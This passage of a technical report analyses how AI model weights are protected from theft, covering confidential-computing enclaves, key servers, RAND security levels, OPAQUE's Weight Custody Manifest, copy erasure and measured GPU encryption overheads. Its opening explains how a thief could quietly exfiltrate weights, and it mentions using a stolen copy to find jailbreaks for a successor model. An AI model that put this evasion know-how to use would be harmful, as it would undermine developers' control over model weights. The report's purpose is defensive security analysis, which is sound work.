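These times assume that no other traffic shares the connection and that the disks keep up. A large transfer at full speed is conspicuous to anyone watching the outgoing traffic, but a thief could spread 2 TB over 30 days at about 6 megabits per second, less than some video streams use. In a cluster that already backs up checkpoints to a cloud service, as the K2 Team's did, one more upload of the right size might look routine. Someone with physical access can use a portable drive, which leaves nothing in the network logs. The storage system may still have recorded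 that an account read the file, but so many programs read checkpoints during training that one extra read is easy to miss.

Using a copy can also reveal it. Users connected Miqu with Mistral almost at once because of its prompt format and performance. A thief who published stolen weights or sold access to them would run a similar risk, particularly if the owner had watermarked them. The 73% in the table assumes that a hidden copy has a 10% chance of being discovered each year, so 0.9³, or about 73%, of such copies would remain undiscovered after three years. That 10% seems too high for a copy run only inside a government's own data centre. For a copy kept in a safe as a reserve, the chance is close to zero, so years without a discovery are almost no evidence that the weights weren't stolen.

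The last row of the first table concerns the developer's decision to accept the lock, which can be evidence about a hidden copy even when the fact that the lock works is not. The lock is less of a burden to a developer that has kept a spare copy, because it can go back to that copy whenever the lock gets in the way. If this makes cheats more willing to agree than honest developers, as the invented figures assume, agreement raises the chance of a hidden copy from 20% to 27%. If honest developers are more willing, agreement lowers it. An inspector would have to know a good deal about the developer to tell which applies.

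Employees who know about a copy may also report it. How strongly their silence suggests that no copy exists depends on how many people would have had to take part and how safe they would feel speaking up, and neither depends on the encryption.

### What a late lock still achieves

Encryption can prevent new copies of a model's weights even if it reveals nothing about past ones. Suppose a model spends six months in readable form and then a year in service, with a 2% chance that someone copies the weights in each month they are readable. Without encryption, the chance of at least one copy over the 18 months is 1 − 0.98¹⁸, or about 30%. If perfect encryption begins at the end of the sixth month and no readable files remain, the chance stays at 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%. Encryption therefore removes nearly two thirds of the risk, but it cannot reduce the 11% from the six months before it began.

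The benefit may be larger than this, because a model in service often runs in many data centres, some owned by other companies. Miqu leaked from a customer, at the stage that encryption covers.

Encryption can also protect later versions of a model, but only if the developer keeps the weights encrypted while training them. If engineers decrypt the finished model on an ordinary cluster to train it further, the new version's weights are readable until they are encrypted, however well the old file was protected. If they continue training inside enclaves, someone with an earlier copy has only the earlier model, which falls further behind with each update.

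### How fast an old copy loses its lead

One measure of how quickly a stolen model loses its advantage is how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, take to catch up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate uses Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The average gap was eight points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

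On that estimate, a thief who copied a leading model on its release day would have a better model than the free alternatives for about four months. A thief who copied it three months before release, during post-training, would have that lead for about seven months.

Epoch's estimate of a four-month lag may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions model developers have not seen, and found that the public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same correction applied to Epoch's figure, the lag would be seven or eight months. But the private benchmarks may overstate the gap, because testers often reach open models through outside hosting companies, some of which run them badly.

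The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about assembling IKEA furniture. A developer that wants to know how long a copy keeps its advantage in, say, cyberattacks would need tests of that ability, for which the general average is a rough substitute.

A model that can help someone break into computers or design a pathogen can still do so two years later, when better models exist. Anyone who has the weights, including someone who stole them, can also strip out the safeguards. For this reason, Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, called the safeguards on open-weight models "effectively meaningless" in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

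A hidden copy's general abilities seem to add little danger once everyone can download an equally good model, as long as companies keep publishing strong ones. They might stop if governments restrict open releases, or they might remove dangerous knowledge before publishing. In either case, the old copy would retain abilities that nobody could get elsewhere. Defences also improve at different speeds. Software companies can often fix the flaws an old model can exploit within weeks, while protection against a new disease takes much longer to build.

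Some people who might steal a model also don't care about its market value. In an informal post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that thieves would generally not profit from selling public access. A state such as Russia, for example, lacks the computing infrastructure to match OpenAI's prices. A thief with other aims could use an old copy to look for weaknesses in its encrypted successor. If the two models are closely related, prompts that defeat the old model's safeguards will often work on the new one, and the thief can search for them without the developer noticing.

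### A standard that records a key's history

Cryptographers have long had to distinguish a key that nobody can copy now from one that nobody could ever have copied. Banks, certificate authorities and cloud companies keep important keys in hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices that use a key on behalf of other computers without releasing it. Many of these devices follow PKCS #11, a standard for how programs communicate with them. The standards body OASIS maintains the standard and published the *PKCS #11 Cryptographic Token Interface Base Specification Version 3.0* in 2020.

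An HSM that follows the standard stores attributes with each key. CKA_EXTRACTABLE is true if a program may export the key from the device, normally in encrypted form. An administrator can change this from true to false but cannot change it back. *Cryptographic Token Interface Standard*, Cryptsoft's online copy of an earlier version, defines another attribute, CKA_NEVER_EXTRACTABLE, as true only if CKA_EXTRACTABLE has never been true. CKA_ALWAYS_SENSITIVE is true only if a related setting, which stops the device from revealing the key in readable form, has always been on. CKA_LOCAL is true if the device generated the key itself, according to Alibaba Cloud's documentation for its HSM service.

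The three keys below are equally hard to export today, but the device describes them differently:

| History of the key | CKA_LOCAL | CKA_EXTRACTABLE | CKA_NEVER_EXTRACTABLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The device generated it and never allowed export | True | False | True |
| The device generated it and allowed export for one day | True | False | False |
| Someone generated it elsewhere and imported it | False | False | False |

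Under the rules that Cryptsoft reproduces, a program must not specify the attributes that record a key's history when it creates, generates or imports the key, so the device sets them. For an imported key, the device sets CKA_NEVER_EXTRACTABLE to false because it cannot determine what happened before the import. The false value means only that another copy could exist, and there may well be none.

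Model weights that a developer encrypts after training are in the same position as the imported key. Even if the encryption key's attributes show that it was generated in the device and was never extractable, that history does not extend to the weights. To produce a similar record for the weights, the hardware would have to protect and track them from the start of training onward. This is much harder than for a key, because an HSM generates a key in a moment on a single device, whereas weights are trained over months on hundreds or thousands of GPUs and leave the GPUs every few hours in a checkpoint. A distant inspector would also need the hardware to sign the record, because otherwise the developer's own software could report any values.

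## Two designs that encrypt a finished model

A hardware security module can record a key's whole history because it generates the key itself, but the systems that companies now offer for encrypting model weights start with weights that already exist on ordinary machines. In June 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a reference design of this kind for running models inside enclaves. In September 2026, the company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard for model builders who hand their weights to customers.

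### How Pattern Labs and Anthropic encrypt the weights

The design in *Confidential Inference Systems* involves the model's owner, the user who supplies questions and the service provider that runs the machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that an attacker may control everything outside the enclave, including the host machine and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. They call the preparation of a model for these conditions provisioning. It normally begins once training is over, and it works roughly like this:

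1. The owner takes the finished weights and the description of the architecture from its own storage.
2. A program encrypts both with a data key.
3. A key server encrypts the data key with a second key, which stays on the server.
4. The owner places the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key in cloud storage. This storage can be less secure than the enclave, since the files are useless without the keys.
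5. An enclave fetches the files and sends the encrypted data key to the server, which decrypts it and returns it after the attestation check described earlier.

The owner has to encrypt the weights, because nobody else has them at that point. Engineers call the use of two keys envelope encryption. With it, the key server doesn't have to process terabytes of weights, and no staff member needs to know a key. To decrypt the weights, a person or program needs permission under the server's policy.

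However, envelope encryption exposes the data key during provisioning, because the program in step 2 has to hold it in readable form. An employee who copied the key could later download the encrypted weights and decrypt them on any computer, without an attestation. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes long, so it would be much easier to smuggle out than the 2 TB of weights in a trillion-parameter model. Encrypting the weights inside an enclave would protect the data key, but the readable weights would still have to reach the enclave from storage outside it.

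### Three places for the key server

The most convenient choice is the key service of the cloud company that hosts the model, used through the owner's account. Some of these services can already check enclave attestations, but an administrator can change the policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an intruder who takes over the owner's administrator account at Amazon Web Services. The intruder finds the encrypted weights in storage, looks up which key encrypted them, adds themselves to the list of permitted users and asks the service to decrypt the weights, all without attacking the enclave. The cloud company could also bypass the policy, which is a serious problem for an owner that chose enclaves because it distrusts the cloud company.

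The owner can instead run a key server on its own machine, so that an intruder in the cloud account can't edit the policy. But the enclave then has to reach the server over an outside network, often the internet, and the owner has to build a server that protects its keys and checks attestations correctly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that both may be challenging. An error in the checking code could release the key to an imitation enclave.

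A key server can also run inside the enclave, where it generates the key and never releases it outside. This removes the outside connection but leaves the engineering difficulties. It also adds another, because some enclaves have no permanent storage and lose the key when they stop. The owner can keep one enclave running all the time and store the key in its encrypted memory, but an outage could then destroy the key unless several enclaves share it.

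Wherever the server is, Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the owner to log every decryption. For particularly risky models, they suggest keeping the server offline until an enclave needs to load the weights. Keeping it offline, like requiring approval by two people, is practical for a finished model but not for a training run that restarts automatically at night.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the owner to control the key server, because anyone else who controls it may be able to decrypt the weights. An outsider who distrusts the owner needs a key server whose rules the owner cannot change alone. A key server inside the enclave comes closest to this, provided the outsider has checked the program that runs there.

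The paper describes a good way to do this check. Each party can read the program's source code, build the program independently and compare the result with the published version. If the build process is fully reproducible, the results are identical and nobody has to trust the company that built the published version. The parties also have to remove old versions from the list of approved programs. Otherwise an attacker could start an outdated enclave with a known flaw, obtain the key legitimately and use the flaw to take the weights.

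### The stage before provisioning

All these protections apply to a model in use. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave training, fine-tuning and interpretability research out of scope, along with the connections between GPUs, which carry heavy traffic during training. They also don't cover other copies of the weights, and they warn that insecure backups may defeat the protections.

They also acknowledge that if the developer trained and finished the model outside an enclave, its weights exist unencrypted at the "pre-provisioning" stage, for instance in the owner's storage. For models that need SL4 or SL5, they name two remedies. The developer can harden the machines that train and provision the model, then destroy the readable weights as soon as provisioning is complete. Or it can train, finish and provision the model inside an enclave, so that no readable copy exists outside.

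### Hardening the training machines

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the hardening only in general terms and call it a best effort. RAND's 2024 report gives more detail on what the hardening could involve, particularly on tracking copies.

At SL2, RAND accepts that researchers may copy weights to other servers inside the company without anyone tracking each copy. The developer must either block copies that break its rules or search the network for them regularly. At SL3, the weights may exist in only a few centrally managed places. Each full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive, and the developer records it. A developer that trained at SL3 should therefore have a complete list of copies to destroy, but one that trained at SL2 may not.

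RAND also suggests limiting how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. In one example, researchers may run any code on a server that can send out only 400 KB an hour. A 4-bit copy of a trillion-parameter model is 500 GB, so getting it out would take more than 140 years. RAND also mentions a looser limit of 1 GB a month per researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. One researcher would need about 42 years to get the copy out, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts could do it in ten months. A 12 TB checkpoint is far too large to send out under either limit, so checkpoints would have to stay on storage behind the same barrier.

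These measures take time to set up. In *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), RAND lists 262 controls, which it expects an organisation could introduce within six to 12 months. A developer that started on the first day of pretraining might finish at about the same time as the model. The developer's list of copies would then be least reliable for the early checkpoints, which are the least valuable, but it could also miss some later ones.

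### Finding and erasing the copies

In the earlier example of a trillion-parameter run on the K2 Team's schedule, the developer had about 220 complete sets of weights in files before post-training began. Post-training and evaluation add more. Erasing them is a different job in each place:

| Copies | How the developer can erase them | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of training and answering servers | Switch off the servers or overwrite the memory | Files that a program saved to a local disk |
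| Checkpoints on shared storage | Delete the files and overwrite or destroy the drives | Automatic snapshots and duplicates, and old data in solid-state drives, which write new data to fresh cells |
| Backups at a cloud company | Delete every stored version | Duplicates that only the cloud company can erase |
| Compressed, merged and test versions | Trace them through records of who made them | Versions under other names, which a search for identical files misses |
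| Copies on researchers' machines and portable drives | Search the machines and ask the staff | Copies that nobody mentions |

Encrypted storage can make checkpoints much easier to erase. If the developer encrypted every checkpoint with a key that never left a hardware security module, it can destroy that key and make all the files unreadable at once, including forgotten backups. This works only for files that are still encrypted. Any program that loaded a checkpoint had the weights in readable form and could have saved an unencrypted copy elsewhere.

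Even an honest developer has reasons to delay destroying the readable weights. It may want to train the model further, which it can't do in an enclave that admits only inference code. It may also worry about losing the model, because if the key exists only in an enclave's memory and the enclave fails, the developer can no longer decrypt the weights. Keeping another readable copy in a safe place would guard against this, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that such a copy may be easier to steal than the encrypted one.

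### Why destruction may satisfy an owner but not an outsider

The developer's own staff and records are the main evidence that the readable copies are gone. This may be good enough for a developer worried about thieves, because it knows which files it meant to keep and has no reason to deceive itself.

An owner also benefits from destroying only some of the copies, because each one it erases lowers the chance of theft. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 late copies remain and each has an independent 1% chance per year of being stolen. The chance that at least one is stolen in a year is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If the owner erases 19 and overlooks one, the chance falls to 1%.

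An outsider who suspects the developer of deliberately keeping a copy gains much less from the erasures, because one copy is enough to evade an agreement and the developer chooses which one survives. If 19 of 20 copies are erased, the developer can still run the model wherever it likes, and the outsider may become too confident.

An inspector can confirm that weights were destroyed only on devices the inspector knows about, and so could miss a copy on a drive in another city. The inspector can watch an engineer shred a drive, and computer scientists have devised ways to check erasure from a distance. In one, the inspector sends enough random data to fill a device's entire memory, then tests whether the device can reproduce it. If it can, there was no room left for the old contents.

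To check the erasures, the outsider needs a trustworthy list of every copy ever made. The copying records that RAND calls for at SL3 could form the basis of that list. They would convince an outsider only if someone other than the developer had kept them since the start of training and the developer could not copy weights without creating an entry. An outsider who arrives only on the day of the destruction cannot check whether the list is complete.

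### Weights that their own developer cannot read

The second remedy fits the suggestion by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, mentioned earlier, to keep the most dangerous models even from their owner from the start of pretraining. A company might lock itself out of its most valuable product because a state's intelligence service can bribe, threaten or impersonate its employees and then read whatever they can read. If no employee can read the weights, recruiting one no longer gives the service a copy directly.

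The suggestion draws on RAND's two highest security levels. SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups, and SL5 is for the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise what RAND wants from enclaves at both levels:

- The enclave must include protection against physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights must be generated and stored inside the enclave.
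- The program in the enclave must be fixed in advance, audited and signed. The audit has to establish that it does not leak the weights and uses them directly only where the task requires it.

The second requirement effectively rules out a key server at the cloud company or on the owner's own machine. At SL5, RAND also forbids any backup method for recovering a key, so the model is permanently lost if every enclave that holds the key fails and the owner has destroyed the readable copies.

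As with the hardware security modules described earlier, the weights may have been copied before they entered the enclave, even if the key was never exposed. None of the three requirements covers those copies, which is why the suggestion to start at pretraining matters.

In such a run, the enclave would generate the random starting weights itself and encrypt every checkpoint before it left the enclave. Post-training, merging and evaluation would also happen inside. When the model was ready, the inference enclave would prove its identity to the training enclave and receive the key directly. If the training enclave ever accepted a readable checkpoint, someone might already have copied its weights, so the guarantee would cover only later training. The overhead of such a run depends heavily on how much data the GPUs exchange, which the next section examines.

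Researchers could still work on a model whose weights they cannot read. One of the SL3 interfaces that RAND recommends lets trusted researchers send lists of numbers into the model and receive the final layer's output. Another lets them send in gradients for the final layer and receive gradients for the inputs. Neither returns the weights. The interfaces need careful design, because a function that returns a single weight on request can reveal all of them if someone calls it often enough. RAND also warns against code that lets an engineer choose any measure of error and see the result, because this can also reveal the weights.

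RAND's requirements call for enclaves "when available". In mid-2024, RAND judged that the technology was not ready for production but was feasible in the near term. It considered SL5 impossible to achieve at the time. The experts it interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that enclaves were an important next step, but they disagreed about much else at SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

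*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on measures that developers must plan years in advance, such as buildings and hardware purchases. A developer that wants this protection from the first training step has to plan for it long before training begins.

The agreement between the two documents is not independent support for the idea. Dan Lahav, chief executive of Pattern Labs (now Irregular), co-wrote RAND's report. He and his colleagues have relevant expertise, but the company's paper extends the report's proposal.

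### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE sells software for running AI inside enclaves. Its Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) addresses a problem with putting a model on machines the customer controls, perhaps in a cloud that must stay within one country's borders. The builder can write restrictions into the contract but has no technical way to enforce them once the weights are on those machines. "WCM protects the model from the customer," OPAQUE's Imran Siddique said, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*.

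The builder encrypts the weights and signs a set of conditions for decrypting them. A key broker, which plays the part of the key server, then enforces the conditions each time a program on the customer's machines wants to use the model:

1. The program asks the broker for a challenge, a value that is valid only once.
2. The processor produces an attestation that ties together the challenge, the fingerprint of the running program and a transport key for this particular launch. If the conditions require it, the GPU supplies an attestation too.
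3. The broker checks the signatures and follows the certificates back to an authority it trusts. It also checks that nobody has revoked them and that the evidence is fresh.
4. If everything matches, the broker uses the transport key to encrypt the decryption key, so that only this program can open it. If anything differs, it sends no key.

Most of this follows the key release described earlier. The challenge adds protection against replay. Without it, a customer could record a valid attestation and send it again after changing the software.

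The builder can also withdraw access later if the conditions change. How quickly this takes effect depends on how often the program must request the key. An enclave that already has the key could keep running the model after the broker starts refusing requests, unless the program checks with the broker regularly and stops if a request is refused.

### What OPAQUE's tests showed

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on separate AMD and Intel servers with enclaves, hosted by Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. It also reports that two independent builds of its software kit gave identical output across 5,948 files. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend this kind of reproducibility for enclave programs. It helps others confirm that the kit matches its source code, but it does not show that the source code is free of flaws.

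The public demonstration does not repeat those hardware runs. Help Net Security found that it runs the broker and the protected program in a single ordinary Python process, with made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder key. No enclave separates the broker from the program, so the demonstration shows the order of the steps without protecting anything.

The accompanying test suite has 91 checks in four levels, of 32, 37, 12 and 10. All of them pass, but they use artificial certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. They test whether the published code follows its own rules, such as refusing a key when the evidence doesn't match. A builder has to run a separate test on a customer's machines to find out whether they will protect its weights.

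Even a successful hardware test would leave one serious weakness. The broker trusts a signature because only a genuine chip should have the key that made it. An attacker who extracts that key can sign a false attestation on an ordinary computer, and the broker will accept it. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on chips with enclaves, and OPAQUE refers to their work but does not claim to have solved the problem. The weakness matters more here than in a rented cloud because the customer the lock is meant to restrain may own the machines and have years of unsupervised access to them.

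### Protection that starts at the builder's door

The manifest protects weights once they leave the builder's own servers. It does not protect them before that, from the first training step to the encryption of the file. The builder's signature shows that the builder set the conditions, but not how many other copies of the weights the builder has, which is information the broker does not need.

Encrypting the model only once it is finished makes commercial sense. The builder pays for the encryption, or chooses a supplier that offers it, and wants protection from customers. Its own readable copies do not threaten it as a customer's would, and it needs them to produce the next version. Encrypting earlier would slow its researchers down without making it any harder for a customer to copy the delivered file.

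Encrypting the delivered copy could also let owners of closed models sell to customers they now turn away. Companies that have to keep AI on their own premises often build their own models or use open ones, according to NVIDIA. Owners of closed models want guarantees before they send their weights to those companies.

Corvex, a company that rents out computing power, offers a similar service, Secure Model Weights, for models on its GPUs. In its announcement, Corvex (2026) claims that weights are readable only inside protected GPU memory while the model is running. This can be true, at most, of the copy on Corvex's machines. The model's builder may have hundreds of readable checkpoints elsewhere, which the service does not protect.

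OPAQUE may eventually cover training as well. When it announced $24 million in new funding in February 2026, OPAQUE (2026) named "confidential AI training" as an area it was expanding into. The announcement is mainly about companies that want to use AI on sensitive data, so the purpose may be to keep training data secret from the machine's operator. An enclave that does this could also keep the weights from the operator, but it would keep them from the model's builder only if the builder could not approve a program that exports them.

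The designs differ most in what they take for granted about the time before encryption:

| Design | State of the weights when its protection begins | What it assumes about earlier copies | Who can confirm the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic, ordinary provisioning | Finished and readable in the owner's storage | The owner keeps any remaining copies safe | The owner |
| The same, with hardened training and destruction | Finished and readable until provisioning is complete | Nobody stole a copy during training, and the owner found and erased all the rest | The owner, or an outsider with a reliable list of copies from the start of training |
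| The same, with training inside an enclave | Random starting numbers inside the enclave | No useful copy existed earlier, and no program exported one later | Anyone who trusts the hardware and has checked the programs and the attestations from the whole run |
| OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest | Finished and about to leave the builder's servers | The builder may keep readable copies and will look after them | The builder |

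## What training in an enclave costs, measured on H100 and B200 GPUs

Training inside enclaves from the first step would leave a developer with far fewer readable copies to find and erase, but the training would take longer. Published measurements of the slowdown range from 3% to a factor of more than 80. The slowdown depends mostly on how often the chips exchange data and whether dedicated hardware or ordinary software encrypts it.

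### Why the cost lies in communication

NVIDIA's confidential mode does not encrypt the GPU's main memory, which sits in the same package as the processor, so the GPU calculates at almost its usual speed. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) measured this on a B300, a later Blackwell GPU. The B300 multiplied large matrices of 16-bit numbers at 1,570 trillion operations a second in confidential mode and 1,574 trillion in normal mode. A chain of 96,000 such multiplications took 7.04 seconds in confidential mode and 7.03 in normal mode.

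Data that leave the package need more protection, because someone with a probe on the circuit board could read or change them. The sender therefore encrypts the data and attaches an authentication tag, a short number computed from the data and a secret key. The receiver recomputes the tag to check that nobody has altered the data, and decrypts them. Yin and Wang found that confidential mode cut the transfer rate between the CPU and the GPU from 55.5 to 11.3 GB a second.

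Training text is compact, so it loads quickly even at the lower rate. A step that reads four million tokens at four bytes each needs 16 MB, which takes about 1.4 milliseconds. Much more data passes between the GPUs, which exchange gradients or intermediate results in every step (collective communication). Inside a server, this data usually travels over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs.

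A GPU can often send data while it calculates something else, so a transfer lengthens the step only when the GPU has to wait for it. That waiting time is exposed communication. Let *c* be its share of a normal, unencrypted step, and *k* the factor by which encryption lengthens it. Then

slowdown = 1 + *c*(*k* − 1)

Suppose a step takes 10 seconds and the GPUs spend 2 of them waiting for data, so *c* is 0.2. If encryption makes the exchanges take 1.5 times as long, the wait grows to 3 seconds and the step to 11, which matches the formula's 1 + 0.2 · 0.5 = 1.1. If the GPUs waited for only half a second of the original 10, the same encryption would lengthen the step by 2.5%.

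The formula is a simplification. A transfer of 4 seconds that runs alongside 5 seconds of calculation adds nothing to a normal step. If encryption doubles the transfer to 8 seconds, the GPU has to wait 3 seconds, even though *c* was zero. The formula also leaves out delays outside communication, such as the extra time the CPU takes to send the GPU a command.

### An early test on one chip

In 2022, Microsoft Research and the British chipmaker Graphcore tested what they believed was the first AI chip with its own enclave. They trained image-recognition networks of three sizes on it (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022, *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs*). The enclave increased training time by 58% for the smallest, ResNet-20, and by 3% for the largest, ResNet-110, from 1,089 to 1,123 seconds.

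Setting up the chip's encryption engines took nearly all of the extra time, and the encrypted transfers accounted for only 1.3% of it. Vaswani and colleagues attributed the slow setup to prototype firmware and expected an enclave's startup time to be negligible for models that train for days or weeks. At the time, the alternative was to train in a CPU enclave, which took 13 to 17 times as long in their tests.

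These results provide little evidence about large models. The prototype software supported only one chip, with about 900 MB of memory, and the hardware did not encrypt the links between chips. Training a model that needs hundreds of chips uses those links in every step.

### Emulated encryption between H100 GPUs

At the University of Southern California, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied training on several NVIDIA H100 GPUs in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. NVIDIA had not released a driver that supported encrypted training across several GPUs in one confidential virtual machine, so the researchers wrote their own code to encrypt and authenticate the data on the GPU's general-purpose cores.

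A test of this emulation compared its training times with those on a single H100 in real confidential mode. The emulated times were within 1.3% of the real ones on average for language models, and within 16% for image models. Because the test used only one GPU, it could not show whether the emulated encryption between GPUs was as fast as NVIDIA's would be.

The researchers used six models: two ResNet image networks, two sizes of BERT (a language model that analyses text) and two sizes of GPT-2, OpenAI's text generator from 2019. The largest, GPT-2 XL, has about 1.5 billion parameters. Each GPU trained a complete copy of the model on different data. At the end of each step, the GPUs had to combine their gradients so that all copies received the same update.

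The operation that does this is an all-reduce. In the common ring version, each GPU sends data only to the next one in a circle. With four GPUs it works like this:

1. Each GPU cuts its gradients into four chunks.
2. In each of three rounds, every GPU sends one chunk to its neighbour, which adds its own values for that chunk. After the third round, each GPU holds the complete sum of a different chunk.
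3. In three more rounds, the GPUs pass the finished sums around the ring until each of them has all four.

Encryption adds work in every round. A GPU cannot add its gradients to encrypted numbers, so it has to check and decrypt the chunk it receives, add its gradients, and encrypt the result before sending it on. With *n* GPUs there are 2(*n* − 1) rounds. Each GPU encrypts once and decrypts once per round, so it performs 4(*n* − 1) operations in total, or 4 with two GPUs, 12 with four and 28 with eight.

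A training step also contains many all-reduces. PyTorch, which Lee and colleagues used, collects gradients in buckets and sends each bucket as soon as it is full, while the GPU is still computing the gradients of other layers. On normal GPUs this hides most of the communication, which took at most 2.6% of the time for GPT-2 XL. But GPT-2 XL filled 142 buckets in a step, so each of the four GPUs had to carry out 12 · 142 = 1,704 encryptions and decryptions, at 12 per all-reduce. ResNet-50 needed only five all-reduces, or 60 operations.

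The slowdowns were very large:

| GPUs | ResNet-50 | Average of the six models | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 times | Not reported | Over 90% of the time went to encryption |
| 4 | 3.29 times | 8.68 times | 41.6 times |
| 8 | Not reported | 16 times | 81.8 times |

By the formula, if *c* was at most 0.026, *k* must have been over 1,500 for GPT-2 XL training to slow down 41.6 times. The model left so little free memory that each GPU could process only one text at a time. This made the slowdown worse, because the GPUs still had to exchange gradients for the entire model, up to about 6 GB. With more text per step, the same exchange would have been a smaller part of the work.

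### Fewer and larger messages

Much of the encryption overhead did not depend on message size. The GPU can encrypt many blocks in parallel, so a larger message uses its cores better. The authentication tag is harder to compute in parallel because each stage of the standard calculation depends on the previous result. Lee and colleagues split each message into chains that the GPU could authenticate in parallel, which helped until the message was too large for the GPU to process all the chains at once.

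They then varied the bucket size for GPT-2 XL. The last column below multiplies the number of transfers by the cost of each:

| Data per transfer | Transfers per step | Encryption cost of one transfer (default = 1) | Total encryption cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 MB (default) | 145 | 1.00 | 145 |
| 123 MB | 49 | 1.08 | 53 |
| 246 MB | 26 | 1.24 | 32 |
| 430 MB | 9 | 1.60 | 14 |
| 861 MB | 8 | 2.69 | 22 |

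At 430 MB, each transfer carried almost ten times as much data as at the default size but took only 60% longer, and total transfer time fell by 90%. Increasing the size to 861 MB eliminated only one more transfer and made each one much slower.

With large buckets, the GPU has to wait longer before it can send the first one, so less of the transfer can overlap with calculation. With encryption, large buckets still made training faster overall. The slowdown for GPT-2 XL fell from 41.6 times to 3.03 times on four GPUs, and to 1.62 times on two GPUs. At a threefold slowdown, a three-month run would still take nine months.

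Lee and colleagues also tried fully sharded training, which helped even more. Each GPU stores only part of the weights and fetches the rest when it needs them. GPT-2 XL then needed five exchanges per step, and encryption on two GPUs added 21%. Tree-shaped all-reduces, in which some GPUs collect gradients from two others, took 1.81 times as long as the ring on average, because the GPUs in the middle of the tree did most of the encryption.

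### Encryption hardware in NVLink

NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode lets customers use several H100s in one enclave by placing eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them in a single confidential virtual machine. The mode protects the weights from the cloud operator's software but not from someone who can tap the link between two GPUs, because NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted to improve performance.

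Blackwell GPUs have encryption circuits in NVLink. According to an answer in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, these circuits run at close to the link's full speed. Driver support came later than the chips. A user in the same thread later confirmed that encryption worked on a server with eight B200s and driver version 590.

Asad and Grunseid measured training on such a server in June 2026 for *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). They work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing and so benefits if the overhead looks low, but their method was careful. They ran each job twice on the same server, with the same disks and GPUs, once in confidential mode and once in normal mode. They also restarted the machine between runs, after an early test without a restart had shown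 a 16% overhead for a job whose true overhead was 2%.

They trained two of the company's own models. One was a dense model with 41 billion parameters, all of which are used for every token. The other was a mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion parameters, which sends each token through only a few of its many specialised blocks.

| Model and number format | Normal step | Confidential step | Slowdown |
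|---|---|---|---|
| 41B dense, bfloat16 | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 1.13 times |
| 41B dense, FP8 | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 1.24 times |
| 43B mixture-of-experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 1.11 times |

Training the dense model involved a lot of communication between GPUs because Asad and Grunseid used tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's calculation across all eight GPUs. The GPUs had to combine their partial results with an all-reduce in every layer before the next layer could begin. In the mixture-of-experts model, each GPU held different experts, so it had to send tokens to the GPUs that held the right experts and collect the results, an exchange known as all-to-all.

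Confidential training is much easier to justify if it takes 11% to 13% longer than if it takes three times as long. But the study covers one server, and Asad and Grunseid report only one pair of times for each configuration. Outsiders cannot repeat the tests exactly without the company's models. Asad and Grunseid also assumed, without testing, that an attacker could not get around NVIDIA's and Intel's protection.

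### How much of the cost is NVLink encryption?

Asad and Grunseid attribute the training slowdown entirely to encrypted communication between GPUs. They call it a hardware floor, meaning that better software cannot remove it. They argue that NVLink encryption slows every byte by about the same amount. Training on more text per step reduces the share of time lost to a fixed delay, but if the GPUs also exchange more data, the share lost to encryption stays roughly the same.

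They measured NVLink separately on four B200s. Dividing the figures for the two modes gives an estimate of *k*:

| Test | Normal | Encrypted | *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading data with the GPU's copy engine | 9,170 GB/s | 8,070 GB/s | 1.14 |
| Reading data with the GPU's general cores | 9,388 GB/s | 7,693 GB/s | 1.22 |
| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | 1.19 |
| All-to-all | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | 1.15 |
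| Very small write to another GPU | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | 3.9 |

Asad and Grunseid report a loss of about 10% for both all-reduce and all-to-all, but their figures imply 16% for all-reduce and 13% for all-to-all.

If their explanation is right and *k* is 1.19, the formula gives a *c* of about 0.7 for the slowdown of 1.13 and about 0.75 for the mixture-of-experts result. The GPUs would have to spend about 70% to 75% of a normal step waiting for one another. That is possible with a layout that communicates this much, but it seems high for a well-tuned run, and the study gives no breakdown of the training step.

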